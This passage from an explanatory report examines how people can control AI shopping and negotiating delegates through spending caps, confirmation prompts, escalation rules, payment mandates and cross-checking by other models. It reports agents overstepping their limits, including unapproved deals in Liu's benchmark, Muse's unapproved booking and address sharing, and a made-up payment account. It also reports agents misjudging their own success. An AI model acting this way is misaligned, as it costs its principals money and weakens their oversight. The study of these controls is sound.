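|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards and penalties | Almost none on the delegate, but can make its provider fix faults | Can make steering unprofitable for the provider | Yes, if they apply to the provider |
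| Better tools and procedures | Often large, because they supply missing facts and steps | Small, unless they also expose the steering | Mostly no |
| Testing and selection | Finds common errors and weak models | Finds steering if the delegate doesn't recognise the test | Partly |
| Monitoring | Catches errors, ideally while the principal can still undo them | Catches steering and may deter it | Yes |
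| Limits on authority | Reduce the largest possible loss | Reduce the largest possible loss | Yes |
| Cover for losses | Repays the principal | Repays the principal if the terms include it | Yes, but doesn't prevent losses |

Testing and selection help with both incompetence and conflicting interests only if the principal checks for both. A more capable model may make fewer errors, and a provider that earns nothing from the sale has less reason to steer the choice, but these may be different products. Tools can also help with some conflicts of interest, since an independent price comparison makes a commission-driven choice easier to spot.

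Limiting an AI agent's authority can reduce losses even when nobody knows whether error or self-interest is causing them, but it also blocks good deals. According to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026), JPMorgan is blocking AI agents from shopping with card details that its customers have given them. This very strict limit prevents bungled and disloyal purchases, but also those that would have gone well. Principals who make the decisions themselves also make mistakes, such as misreading checkout screens.

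A wrong diagnosis wastes the money spent on the remedy and leaves the loss in place. Suppose a firm's delegate loses $12,000 a year by choosing expensive suppliers. If the cause is error, a $5,000 tool that compares full prices will stop the loss. If the cause is a commission, the tool won't help, but switching to an independent provider for the same $5,000 will. The right remedy leaves the firm $7,000 better off and the wrong one leaves it $5,000 worse off, so a misdiagnosis costs $12,000.

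Suppose the firm could instead have an employee approve unusual purchases, which costs $3,000 and halves the loss whether the cause is incompetence or conflicting interests. This leaves the firm $3,000 better off. The firm should choose the remedy for one cause only if it is more than two thirds sure of that cause. Otherwise, approval is the better choice. Both buying the tool and switching providers would leave it only $2,000 better off in total.

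When incompetence and conflicting interests are equally likely explanations, a test that reliably tells them apart is worth up to $4,000, the difference between $7,000 and $3,000. Swapping the suppliers' positions on the page and running the delegate a few dozen times would probably cost far less.

Mistaking a conflict of interest for error may cost a firm more over time than the reverse, because the firm may keep buying upgrades from the company that profits from its losses. A firm that wrongly suspects a conflict and switches providers will usually find that the new delegate makes similar errors, and may then look for another explanation.

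### Care and loyalty in law

The law makes a similar distinction. Agents, trustees and company directors generally owe a duty of care, which requires them to do the job with reasonable skill and diligence. They also owe a duty of loyalty, which forbids them from putting their own or someone else's interests ahead of those of the people they serve.

The remedies for breaking these duties differ. If the bakery's human buyer carelessly pays $18,500 for the $17,000 van, he may have to compensate the bakery for the extra $1,500. If he pays $17,000 but secretly takes $500 from the seller, a court can make him hand over the $500 even if the bakery has lost nothing. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, allows a company's charter to exempt directors from paying damages for careless decisions, but not for disloyal ones.

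It is hard to apply rules about disloyalty to a delegate if nobody knows whether it has motives. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose to avoid the question. They argue that current AI programs don't have intentions in the way that people do, and that rules depending on intention could therefore let the users of AI escape liability. The law already has two ways of dealing with this kind of problem:

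- It can ascribe an intention. A court would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions.
- It can use an objective standard, which compares conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, whatever the actor was thinking. Negligence law already treats people this way.

Ayres and Balkin argue that responsibility falls on the people and companies that design, train and use the program, and that nobody should get a lighter duty by replacing a human agent with an AI. A firm that uses AI for a fiduciary task, in which the firm must act in a client's interests, should owe that client the highest level of care.

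They defend this by asking why the law ever considers people's actual intentions. American courts do so in free-speech cases, for example, partly because people might otherwise keep quiet for fear of a lawsuit. An AI program has no liberty to protect and no fear of being sued, so this reason doesn't apply to it.

Ayres and Balkin compare a language model that invents facts to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist. Its designers should test it, reduce foreseeable risks and warn users, but a warning wouldn't excuse a bad design. They were writing about defamation, but the same approach would suit a hallucinated term in a sale. Fowler could argue that a reasonably designed agent would have asked him before paying for the eggs, and he wouldn't need to prove why Operator bought them.

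Objective standards can also cover some disloyalty. A rule against undisclosed commissions applies whether or not the commission influenced the delegate. But a court that wants to punish a company more severely for knowingly keeping a profitable fault still has to examine what its staff knew.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, give intention a larger role. They cite experiments in which autonomous agents kept pursuing a goal and formed strategies that nobody had specified, and they propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose. They think the law can do this without making AI systems legal persons. This approach may become more useful if delegates increasingly pursue their own aims. For ordinary overpayments, the objective standard seems better, because a customer who lost $30 can't be expected to run the experiments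 needed to establish a motive.

However, Ayres and Balkin's proposal doesn't guarantee that the principal gets his money back. They would hold him to the contracts his AI makes, even if he didn't know what it was doing, and they cite a Connecticut statute under which electronic agents can form a contract that no human has reviewed. He would have to pay the seller first and then try to recover the money from the AI's provider. American courts often reject negligence and product-liability claims for purely financial losses, so he may have to rely on whatever remedies his contracts provide.

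### What American Express and Target promise

In April 2026, American Express announced cover for agent errors, under fairly narrow conditions set out in its *The next generation of commerce*. The cover is for US cards, and the agent must be registered with American Express and have sent it the customer's "authenticated purchase intent", a record of the instructions the customer approved. An error is eligible if the purchase departs from that record. The customer must start a return where possible, after which the cover can include the full price and other reasonable charges the error caused.

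The company may refuse a claim if it can't verify what the customer wanted, for example because he asked for the "best" product or something "really nice". This is a practical example of Hendry's problem of specifying objectives. The delegate may have made a terrible choice, but the record contains nothing definite enough to compare it with.

In October, American Express published a technical framework for creating these records. ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) explains that the customer first approves instructions, such as a merchant and a maximum budget. The system then issues a token, which the agent uses to obtain a payment credential that replaces the real card number. etailment's *American Express* (2026) reports that customers can also set conditions, such as buying travel insurance only after the agent has booked the flights.

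The framework is meant to stop errors as well as document them. Infobae's *Crean un sistema para frenar compras no autorizadas por humanos* (2026) relays an American Express executive's example of a customer who asks for white Nike shoes in size 9 and an agent that mistakenly places the order with Adidas. The system would block the payment. American Express also said it hadn't yet seen a rise in disputes involving agents. None of this was in live use in October, and the company still says it will offer the cover "in the future".

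Target's promise to customers is much weaker. Under its *Terms & Conditions* (2026), a customer who authorises an AI agent is responsible for what it does within the permissions he has approved. He must review its activity and promptly report anything outside those permissions, and Target accepts no responsibility for what an outside company's agent does. TechSpot concludes that customers must pay even if the agent orders the wrong items. That is broadly right for mistakes within the agent's permissions, but Target also says that it will consider the evidence of authorisation and the applicable law in a dispute. The permissions can include starting a return, so the agent may be able to undo some of its mistakes.

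The two policies can apply to the same purchase. If a registered agent buys the wrong blender from Target with an American Express card, Target can treat the sale as authorised while American Express repays the customer. Target's policy determines who is responsible for the order, while American Express has offered to bear part of the cost.

Under its arrangement, American Express decides which agents to register and would pay for their errors, so it also has a reason to test them and remove the worst. A retailer that gets paid even when an agent errs has less reason to do so, although returns and angry customers cost it something.

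American Express compares the purchase with the instructions the customer approved, so it doesn't need to know why an agent made a mistake. But its coverage leaves out most bad deals. If a customer approves any pair of white running shoes under $100, and the agent pays $95 for a pair that another shop sells for $80, the customer has no claim, whether the agent overlooked the cheaper shop or the agent's maker earned a commission from the more expensive one.

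## How should spending caps, confirmations and escalation rules be set?

American Express's cover would repay a principal only after a bad purchase. To prevent the purchase, she can cap what the delegate may spend, require it to get her approval before it pays (a confirmation checkpoint), and specify which unusual or uncertain cases it must hand to a human (an escalation rule). The strictest setting isn't always the best, because each of these controls makes her miss deals or takes up time.

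### Spending caps

In the earlier example of 1,000 purchases at $100 each, ordinary slips cost $2 a purchase and one purchase in 500 lost $5,000. If a cap holds the rare loss to $300, the expected loss per purchase is

$2 + (1/500 × $300) = $2.60

The expected total falls from $12,000 to $2,600. The cap does nothing about the $2 slips, which now make up most of the loss.

The cap also blocks good deals. If the firm would have gained $200 from each of 30 larger purchases over the same period, the cap costs it $6,000 in missed gains, and the saving shrinks from $9,400 to $3,400. With 47 such purchases, there is no saving left. The firm can avoid most of this cost by having an employee handle the larger purchases.

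A spending limit per deal fails when the delegate splits an order. Under a $300 limit, the delegate can still buy 51 chairs in 17 orders of three. It may do this without meaning to evade the limit, by trying a smaller order after a large one fails. The $50,000 bill in Churchill's account built up from thousands of small requests.

A spending limit per period catches split orders. If the firm makes its 1,000 purchases over a year, it spends just under $2,000 a week. A weekly limit of $3,000 would therefore rarely interfere with normal business, and it would stop the chair purchases after ten orders at most. A limit per seller reduces what a fake shop or a successful prompt injection can take, but a fraudster can run several shops, so the firm still needs the weekly limit.

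Spending limits also don't cover promises. The agent behind Happy Hour spent nothing when it sold its discounted store credit. A delegate that sells needs a minimum price and limits on the credit, refunds and discounts it may grant.

Kiplinger cites a suggestion from Aaron Painter, the chief executive of Nametag, that consumers give an agent its own checking account with a limited balance. The bank then enforces the spending cap, whatever the agent does. KSL reports that Visa is building spending limits and approval controls into its payment systems for agents.

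### Caps for biased and error-prone delegates

Economists have mostly studied caps as a remedy for bias. Bengt Holmström, in *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984), considered a principal who can't pay an agent for results but can limit the agent's choices. Some freedom is useful because the agent knows more than the principal, but too much lets the agent serve his own interests. Ricardo Alonso and Niko Matouschek, in *Optimal Delegation* (2008), worked out more generally when the principal should allow every choice within a range, and when she should also forbid some choices in the middle of it.

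Suppose a firm needs laptops. The right amount to spend on each depends on the job and is equally likely to be anything from $500 to $1,500, and only the delegate finds out which. The firm's loss grows with the square of the miss. The delegate's maker earns a commission, so the delegate always tries to spend $200 too much, and if it hits the cap it buys the best laptop the cap allows. The best cap *C* satisfies

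*C* = E[right amount | the delegate tries to spend more than *C*]

This is because moving the cap only affects the purchases it restricts. The firm gains by raising the cap if the right amount for those laptops averages more than *C*, and by lowering it if the average is less. In this example the best cap is $1,300. It restricts the delegate when the right amount is between $1,100 and $1,500, and those amounts average $1,300. If the bias is $400, the best cap falls to $1,100. At $500 or more, the firm should allow no discretion and spend $1,000 every time.

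Now suppose the delegate is unbiased and picks the right amount 499 times out of 500, but tries to spend far too much the other time. The same condition gives a cap of about $1,457. The cap only needs to stop gross errors, so it can be set near the top of the normal range.

Frequent small errors need a tighter cap. If the delegate is always off by $200, too high as often as too low, the best cap is $1,300, the same as for the commission-driven delegate. Only the upward errors push a purchase past that cap, so the overspending looks the same in both cases. The firm can therefore set the cap without knowing whether the delegate is error-prone or biased. But because the error-prone delegate also underspends, it needs a minimum of $700 as well, which would never restrict a delegate that always overspends.

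A biased delegate may look for ways around the cap, so limits per period matter more if the firm suspects a conflict of interest. If an order above the cap fails and nobody buys the laptop, the cap should be higher than one based on these figures.

### When a confirmation is worth the interruption

Let *p* be the chance that a purchase is wrong, *q* the chance that the principal notices when the delegate asks her, *L* the loss she would avoid, and *c* the cost of her attention. Asking is worthwhile when

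*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

Suppose 2% of a delegate's purchases are wrong, the user catches 70% of those when asked to confirm, and her attention is worth $1 per confirmation. The delegate should then ask her to confirm a purchase when the possible loss is above $1 / (0.02 × 0.7), or about $71.

Fowler's $31.43 eggs fall below that threshold, but the purchase was outside his mandate, so the chance of error was much higher than 2%. If half of all purchases outside the mandate are wrong, asking is worthwhile above about $3. The threshold should therefore depend on the kind of purchase as well as its price. It should also be a little higher if a good offer might expire while the delegate waits for an answer.

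The value of *q* depends on what the principal sees. Operator got its own total wrong, so a confirmation should take the figure from the shop's checkout, not the delegate's summary. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents damaging users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent approve everything automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A "Confirm booking?" button with no notice that the booking is non-refundable has the same flaw.

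### Approval by habit

People also stop reading confirmation requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests for permission. This is weak evidence of carelessness, because most of the requests are harmless. But Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers use the agent, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

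With *p* at 2% and *c* at $1, these rates change the confirmation threshold considerably:

| Chance that the human catches the error | Ask when the possible loss is above |
|---|---|
| 70% | $71 |
| 17% | $294 |
| 13.6% | $368 |
| 5% | $1,000 |

Confirming by reflex takes less attention than checking carefully. If it uses only 10 cents' worth of attention, the last threshold drops to $100, but a check that misses 95% of errors gives little protection. Each unnecessary question also makes the principal less likely to catch an error in a later one.

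The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than people spending their own money. Anthropic also published the figures to justify replacing most of these requests with an automated check. Still, software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents rely heavily on user approval, and that often the only alternative is an automated reviewer that users have little control over.

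Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, a much higher rate than for single commands. They may read plans more carefully, or plans may more often differ from what they wanted. Either way, it seems better for a shopping agent to ask for confirmation once, just before payment and with the whole order on the screen, than on every page.

Rules that the principal writes in advance can also reduce the number of questions. But *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites earlier findings that permissions granted in advance may not fit later situations. For example, a rule that allows all orders from a trusted grocer would also allow a mistaken order for 3,000 napkins.

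### Does the delegate know when it is unsure?

The delegate could ask far fewer questions if it asked only when it was likely to be wrong. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the best rule. If *r* is the delegate's chance of being right, acting alone has an expected cost of (1 − *r*)*L*, so it should ask when

*r* < 1 − *c*/*L*

If a question costs $1 (*c*) and a mistake costs $4 (*L*), the delegate should ask when it is less than 75% sure. This assumes the human always gives the right answer. If she catches only a fraction *q* of the errors, the threshold falls to 1 − *c*/(*qL*), which is 50% when she catches half.

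They then tested eight models on decisions such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, telling each model how accurate a simple prediction rule was for that kind of case. They estimated that the accuracy at which a model would act alone half the time was 53% for GPT-5-mini, 56% for Qwen3.5-9B and 91% for GPT-5-nano. By their estimate, Llama 3.3 70B would have asked more often than not even at 100%. The same instruction to "ask if unsure" could therefore lead one delegate to interrupt constantly and another to interrupt almost never.

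Without the accuracy figure, the models were overconfident in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% against an actual 78%. But its estimates were up to 38 percentage points too low on some loan decisions and up to 27 points too high when judging whether comments were toxic.

Telling a model the penalty for mistakes improved its decisions about whether to ask a question, if it also had time to reason. When the penalty for a mistake was four times that for a question, GPT-5-mini's share of correct decisions rose from 64.7% to 87.1%, and Qwen3.5-9B's from 62.0% to 78.8%. Training brought Qwen to 100%, but only when the prompt stated how likely the model was to be right. Without that figure, which a shopping delegate will rarely be given, the trained model made one up and scored about 84%.

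Agents that work through long tasks seem to judge themselves even worse. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks, then had the same models estimate the chance that each solution worked. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73%, but only 35% of its solutions worked. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 77% against an actual 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 61% against 27%. An earlier study which they cite, by Barkan and colleagues (2025), also found that models systematically overestimated their success on programming tasks.

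The models could barely tell their successes from their failures. Given one of each, they rated the success higher only 51% to 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Raising the threshold would correct for a delegate that was equally overconfident about everything, but it would do little to separate these models' successes from their failures.

Drops in confidence during the work didn't predict failure either. Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through a task to 17% at three quarters, and the drop was slightly larger on tasks the model completed successfully. A rule that called in a human whenever confidence dropped would have interrupted successful tasks as often as failing ones.

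Newer models may do better, and buying a television is different from fixing software, but Rabanser and colleagues found the same weakness in recent models on general research tasks. Shaikh's theoretical paper *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) similarly concludes that "confidently wrong" predictions most limit an agent that decides for itself when to hand over. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), unwarranted certainty accounts for 237 user reports of failed delegation, or 3.6% of the total. The true share could be higher, since users can report only the wrong answers they notice.

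### Triggers that don't depend on the delegate's judgement

A principal can instead require approval based on facts that ordinary software can check. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a system that blocks some actions outright, allows low-risk ones, and sends everything else to a human. It sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them. For AI delegates, several such triggers would probably have caught the errors described so far:

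| Trigger | Error it would probably have caught | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Total above a set amount | The $30,000 speaking slot at Davos | Misses small errors and split orders |
| Non-refundable payment | The Airbnb that Muse booked | Fails if the seller's terms are unclear |
| Sale below cost | Claudius's tungsten cubes | Needs an accurate record of costs |
| Quantity far above expected use | Mona's 3,000 rubber gloves | Needs an estimate of expected use |
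| Payment account not on an approved list | The Venmo account that Claudius made up | Questions honest new accounts too |
| Purchase outside the mandate | Fowler's eggs | Needs a clear mandate |

Even imperfect triggers can make confirmations much more useful. Suppose 20 of 1,000 purchases are wrong, and triggers flag 50 purchases, including 12 of the wrong ones. A flagged purchase then has a 24% chance of being wrong, so with *q* at 70% and *c* at $1, asking is worthwhile for flagged purchases above about $6. The other purchases have only a 0.8% chance of being wrong, which raises their threshold to about $170. If most purchases are small, the principal gets about 50 questions instead of up to 1,000, and is more likely to read them.

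Escalation also has to happen early enough. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that handing a decision to a human recovers the most before the agent has committed itself, and may recover less as the effects of its actions accumulate. A delegate that waits may learn whether it needs help, but it may also do something irreversible. For a purchase, the natural time to escalate is after the final price appears and before payment.

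### The "ask me first" band

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested whether agents respect this kind of rule. Its benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, gives each agent two limits. In one scenario, the agent negotiates a $5,450 hospital bill for a patient called Ethan. It may settle for $2,650 or less on its own, must ask him before agreeing to anything between $2,650 and $3,600, and must never agree to more. Some scenarios also require permission before the agent shares a document, such as Ethan's pay stubs. A simple program plays the principal, and asking it uses one of the agent's ten turns.

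Liu ran 17 open-weight models on 1,435 scenarios. An agent breaches its authority if it agrees to a deal in the "ask me first" band without approval or shares a protected document without permission. The figures are percentages of all scenarios.

| Model | Breached authority | Broke the final limit | Revealed the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 23 | 6 | 32 |
| Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B | 20 | 3 | 80 |
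| Qwen3.5-2B | 19 | 13 | 52 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 17 | 4 | 44 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 16 | 2 | 37 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 16 | 3 | 74 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 15 | 1 | 12 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 13 | 3 | 18 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12 | 4 | 40 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 9 | 2 | 17 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 9 | 26 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 8 | 4 | 22 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 7 | 2 | 52 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4 | 5 | 33 |
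| Granite-4.2-30B | 2 | 1 | 48 |

Most models breached their authority more often than they broke the final limit. They were also far more likely to reveal that limit to the other side than to break it. Once told the limit, Liu's counterparty offers exactly that amount and refuses to move, though most current AI negotiators are less harsh. Even so, a principal who can enforce her cap through the payment system may do better to keep it from the delegate. She can give the delegate only the lower limit and have it ask about anything beyond that, though she will then hear about some hopeless offers.

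In 30% of the situations, the principal tightened the limit at the third turn. Of the agreements that followed, 13% met the old limit but not the new one. A payment system that checks the current limit would block such a deal, but the principal might still have to get out of an agreement her delegate had made.

Some agents asked the principal to approve an amount that the other side hadn't offered. This happened in 27% of scenarios with gpt-oss-20b, which also had unusual trouble with the required message format, and in at most 7% with any other model. A principal who approves such a request may think she has a deal when she doesn't.

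Liu tried three remedies on Qwen3.5-9B. Adding a checklist of duties to its instructions reduced breaches of authority from 12% to 8%. A longer set of loyalty instructions reduced them to 3%, but the share of negotiations ending in a deal also fell, from 59% to 26%. Software that blocked unauthorised steps reduced breaches to 2%, and 54% of negotiations still ended in a deal. The software didn't read the messages, so it couldn't stop the agent from revealing private information.

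These models were fairly small, and Liu turned off extended reasoning where he could, so the most capable commercial agents may ask more reliably. The software block has the advantage of not depending on the model's judgement.

### Which agents ask before they buy

In late 2026, the main shopping agents follow different rules for purchases. According to Infostart, Amazon's Alexa for Shopping buys a product automatically once it reaches a price the user has set. Google's Universal Cart tracks prices and stock but doesn't buy automatically. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, so far open only to American Pro subscribers, buys with the user's approval. In a survey by America's National Retail Federation, which Infostart also reports, only 6% of people who use AI buy things with it, and 45% said nothing would persuade them to let it buy for them.

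Meta says Muse asks permission before sensitive actions such as sending messages or making purchases, according to Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace*. The Standard's *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps to send emails* reports that a separate agent monitors Muse's planned actions and sometimes makes it ask for authorisation.

These safeguards don't seem to have been enough. The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent* carries a Reuters report based on more than two dozen internal posts by Meta employees. One post describes the unapproved Airbnb booking. Other employees said Muse had made up prices for products they bought, which cost them money. Meta called the examples isolated incidents, and its terms hold users responsible for what the agent does.

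Nobody has published a log that explains the booking, but Muse may have taken permission to plan a trip as permission to pay for one. Mint suggests a similar explanation for why Muse gave the Toronto man's address to a buyer. He had let it handle the sale of a keyboard, and it apparently treated the pickup as part of the job. It also sent the buyer an automatic message saying "Yep, I'm here!" when the seller wasn't available.

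A payment system can require proof of approval instead of relying on the agent to ask. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, does this with digitally signed records called mandates. When the customer is present, she signs a cart mandate, which fixes the exact items and price. If Muse had needed a cart mandate to pay for the Airbnb, a vague instruction about the trip wouldn't have been enough.

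A customer can sign an intent mandate in advance if she won't be present for the purchase, for example when she wants concert tickets the moment they go on sale. The mandate sets conditions such as a maximum price. Her signature shows what she allowed, but not whether she read the mandate carefully or chose a sensible limit. If she authorizes up to $1,000 but expects to pay $200, a $900 ticket still meets her conditions.

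## Does a second AI agent catch the first one's errors?

A payment system can enforce a principal's limit but can't judge whether a price within it is sensible. A principal could ask another AI agent to check, or have several agents vote. How much this helps depends on whether the agents make the same mistakes.

Suppose three agents each judge whether to make a purchase, each is wrong 10% of the time, and the principal follows the majority. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is

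3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

Now suppose half of each agent's errors come from a shared cause, such as a misleading product page, that makes all three wrong at once. This happens 5% of the time. The rest of the time, each agent errs independently with a probability of about 5.3%, which keeps its overall error rate at 10%. The majority is then wrong in

5% + 95% × 0.8% ≈ 5.8%

of cases. With a hundred agents the independent errors would almost never decide the vote, but the 5% would remain. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves a more general version of this limit: if a common factor correlates the models' errors, the error rate of a majority vote doesn't fall to zero however many models take part.

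### Approval from both or from either

The principal also has to decide how to combine the verdicts. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) compared two kinds of organisation whose members sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval at every level. In a polyarchy, any one decision-maker can approve it. For example, an inventor turned down by one investor can go to another.

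Suppose each agent approves 90% of good deals and 10% of bad ones, independently of the others:

| Who must approve | Good deals approved | Bad deals approved |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 90% | 10% |
| Both of two agents | 81% | 1% |
| Either of two agents | 99% | 19% |
| Two of three agents | 97.2% | 2.8% |

Compared with a single agent, requiring both gives up 9% of the good deals and blocks another 9% of the bad ones. It is therefore worthwhile when

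*πL* > (1 − *π*)*G*

where *π* is the share of proposals that are bad, *L* is the loss on a bad deal and *G* is the gain on a good one. When the inequality goes the other way, accepting either approval is better than relying on one agent.

If 5% of proposals are bad and a good one gains $10, the expected gain from good proposals equals the expected loss from bad ones when a bad deal loses $190. A $500 non-refundable booking could lose more than that, so it should need both approvals. For $500 headphones that the principal could return for $15, one of the two approvals is enough.

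A vote of two out of three beats a single agent on both counts, but the principal has to pay for three checks. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, work out how large a committee should be and how much agreement it should require when each evaluation costs something. Sah (1991) points out that the engineering theorem on building a completely reliable system from unreliable components requires an infinite number of components, and therefore an infinite cost.

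Shared errors weaken the case for double approval. If the two agents share half their errors, as in the first example, they both approve 5.3% of bad deals, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

### Programs that fail together

Software engineers once hoped to get reliable programs by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the program with each other, and each version had to pass 200 tests.

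Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been only about 126 such inputs. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

Programs from different universities shared the same faults. For example, more than one programmer overlooked one of the possible arrangements when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They didn't blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to correct. Supporters of the voting technique criticised the experiment, and the two researchers published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

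Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Out of a million inputs, 429 made two or more of these 48 programs fail, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

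Voting still helped. The average program failed 387 times, while the average group of three, deciding by majority, failed 131 times. About 68% of the groups never failed. But if the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed less than once, so shared errors removed much of the benefit. Unlike Knight and Leveson, Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. A vague mandate could likewise cause shared errors among AI delegates, since they would all have to interpret the same unclear sentence.

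### Models that choose the same wrong answer

Language models also tend to agree when they are wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and 349 models' answers to another 12,032. When two of the 71 models were both wrong on a question, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among the 349 models, whose questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

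Models from the same company agreed on their errors more often, by about 2 percentage points in the smaller group and 7 in the larger. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and similar factors. Some of this agreement may be harmless, because good models would appear to make the same error if the answer key were wrong. But when one model was used to mark another, it overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same answer.

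Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a related bias. They measured how alike two models are by

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show. Nine models then judged the written answers of 39 others without seeing the correct ones. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%.

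Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. The study covers multiple-choice questions and doesn't establish why this happens.

### Do current models check each other better?

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested newer models as judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. Each judge chose the better of two answers to a prompt. The researchers then used the average correlation between the judges' errors to calculate how many independent judges each group was equivalent to, just as the 784 purchases by 28 employees were equivalent to only about 334 independent ones.

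These are the results on 400 pairs of answers:

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All six of these frontier models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
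| The six frontier and five small models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Three judges with 92% accuracy and independent errors would reach about 98% by majority vote. GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 gained only about one percentage point from voting, although they came from three different companies. Across the frontier models, the error correlation was 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 among the Gemini models, so mixing providers made almost no difference. Hossain and colleagues don't identify the cause. Some of the correlation may come from pairs where the official preference is debatable. Such pairs would make up a larger share of the remaining errors as judges improve.

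Mixing strong and weak models improved accuracy more. Adding the five small models to the six frontier ones raised the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%, although the small models were much less accurate. The three best models alone were still more accurate, but on a second set of 300 pairs, about safety, the mixed group scored 71.3% and the trio 68.0%.

A majority vote among many models can also be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority of 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but voting didn't always select its answer. Using a different kind of judge may not help much either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of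 Jev, a specialised judging model.

The results are more encouraging when one model checks another's finished work. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 open models on nine sets of problems. It measured the gain from a checker as the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. If a delegate is right 80% of the time and 90% of the answers its checker accepts are right, the gain is 10 percentage points. The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers, larger when they checked other models in the same family, and largest when they checked models from a different family.

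Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept a wrong answer if it came from themselves or another model in their family. This fits the trouble Anthropic had with Seymour Cash, the AI manager that ran on the same model as the shopkeeper it supervised. Lu and colleagues' finding about model families seems to conflict with Hossain and colleagues' finding about providers. But Lu and colleagues also found that the benefit of using a checker from a different family shrinks as the two models' answers become more alike, and today's leading models may give similar answers whatever company made them.

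### Voting before the offer goes out

In a negotiation, the agents have to vote before anyone commits, because if three delegates each bid for the same desk, the seller can take the highest bid.

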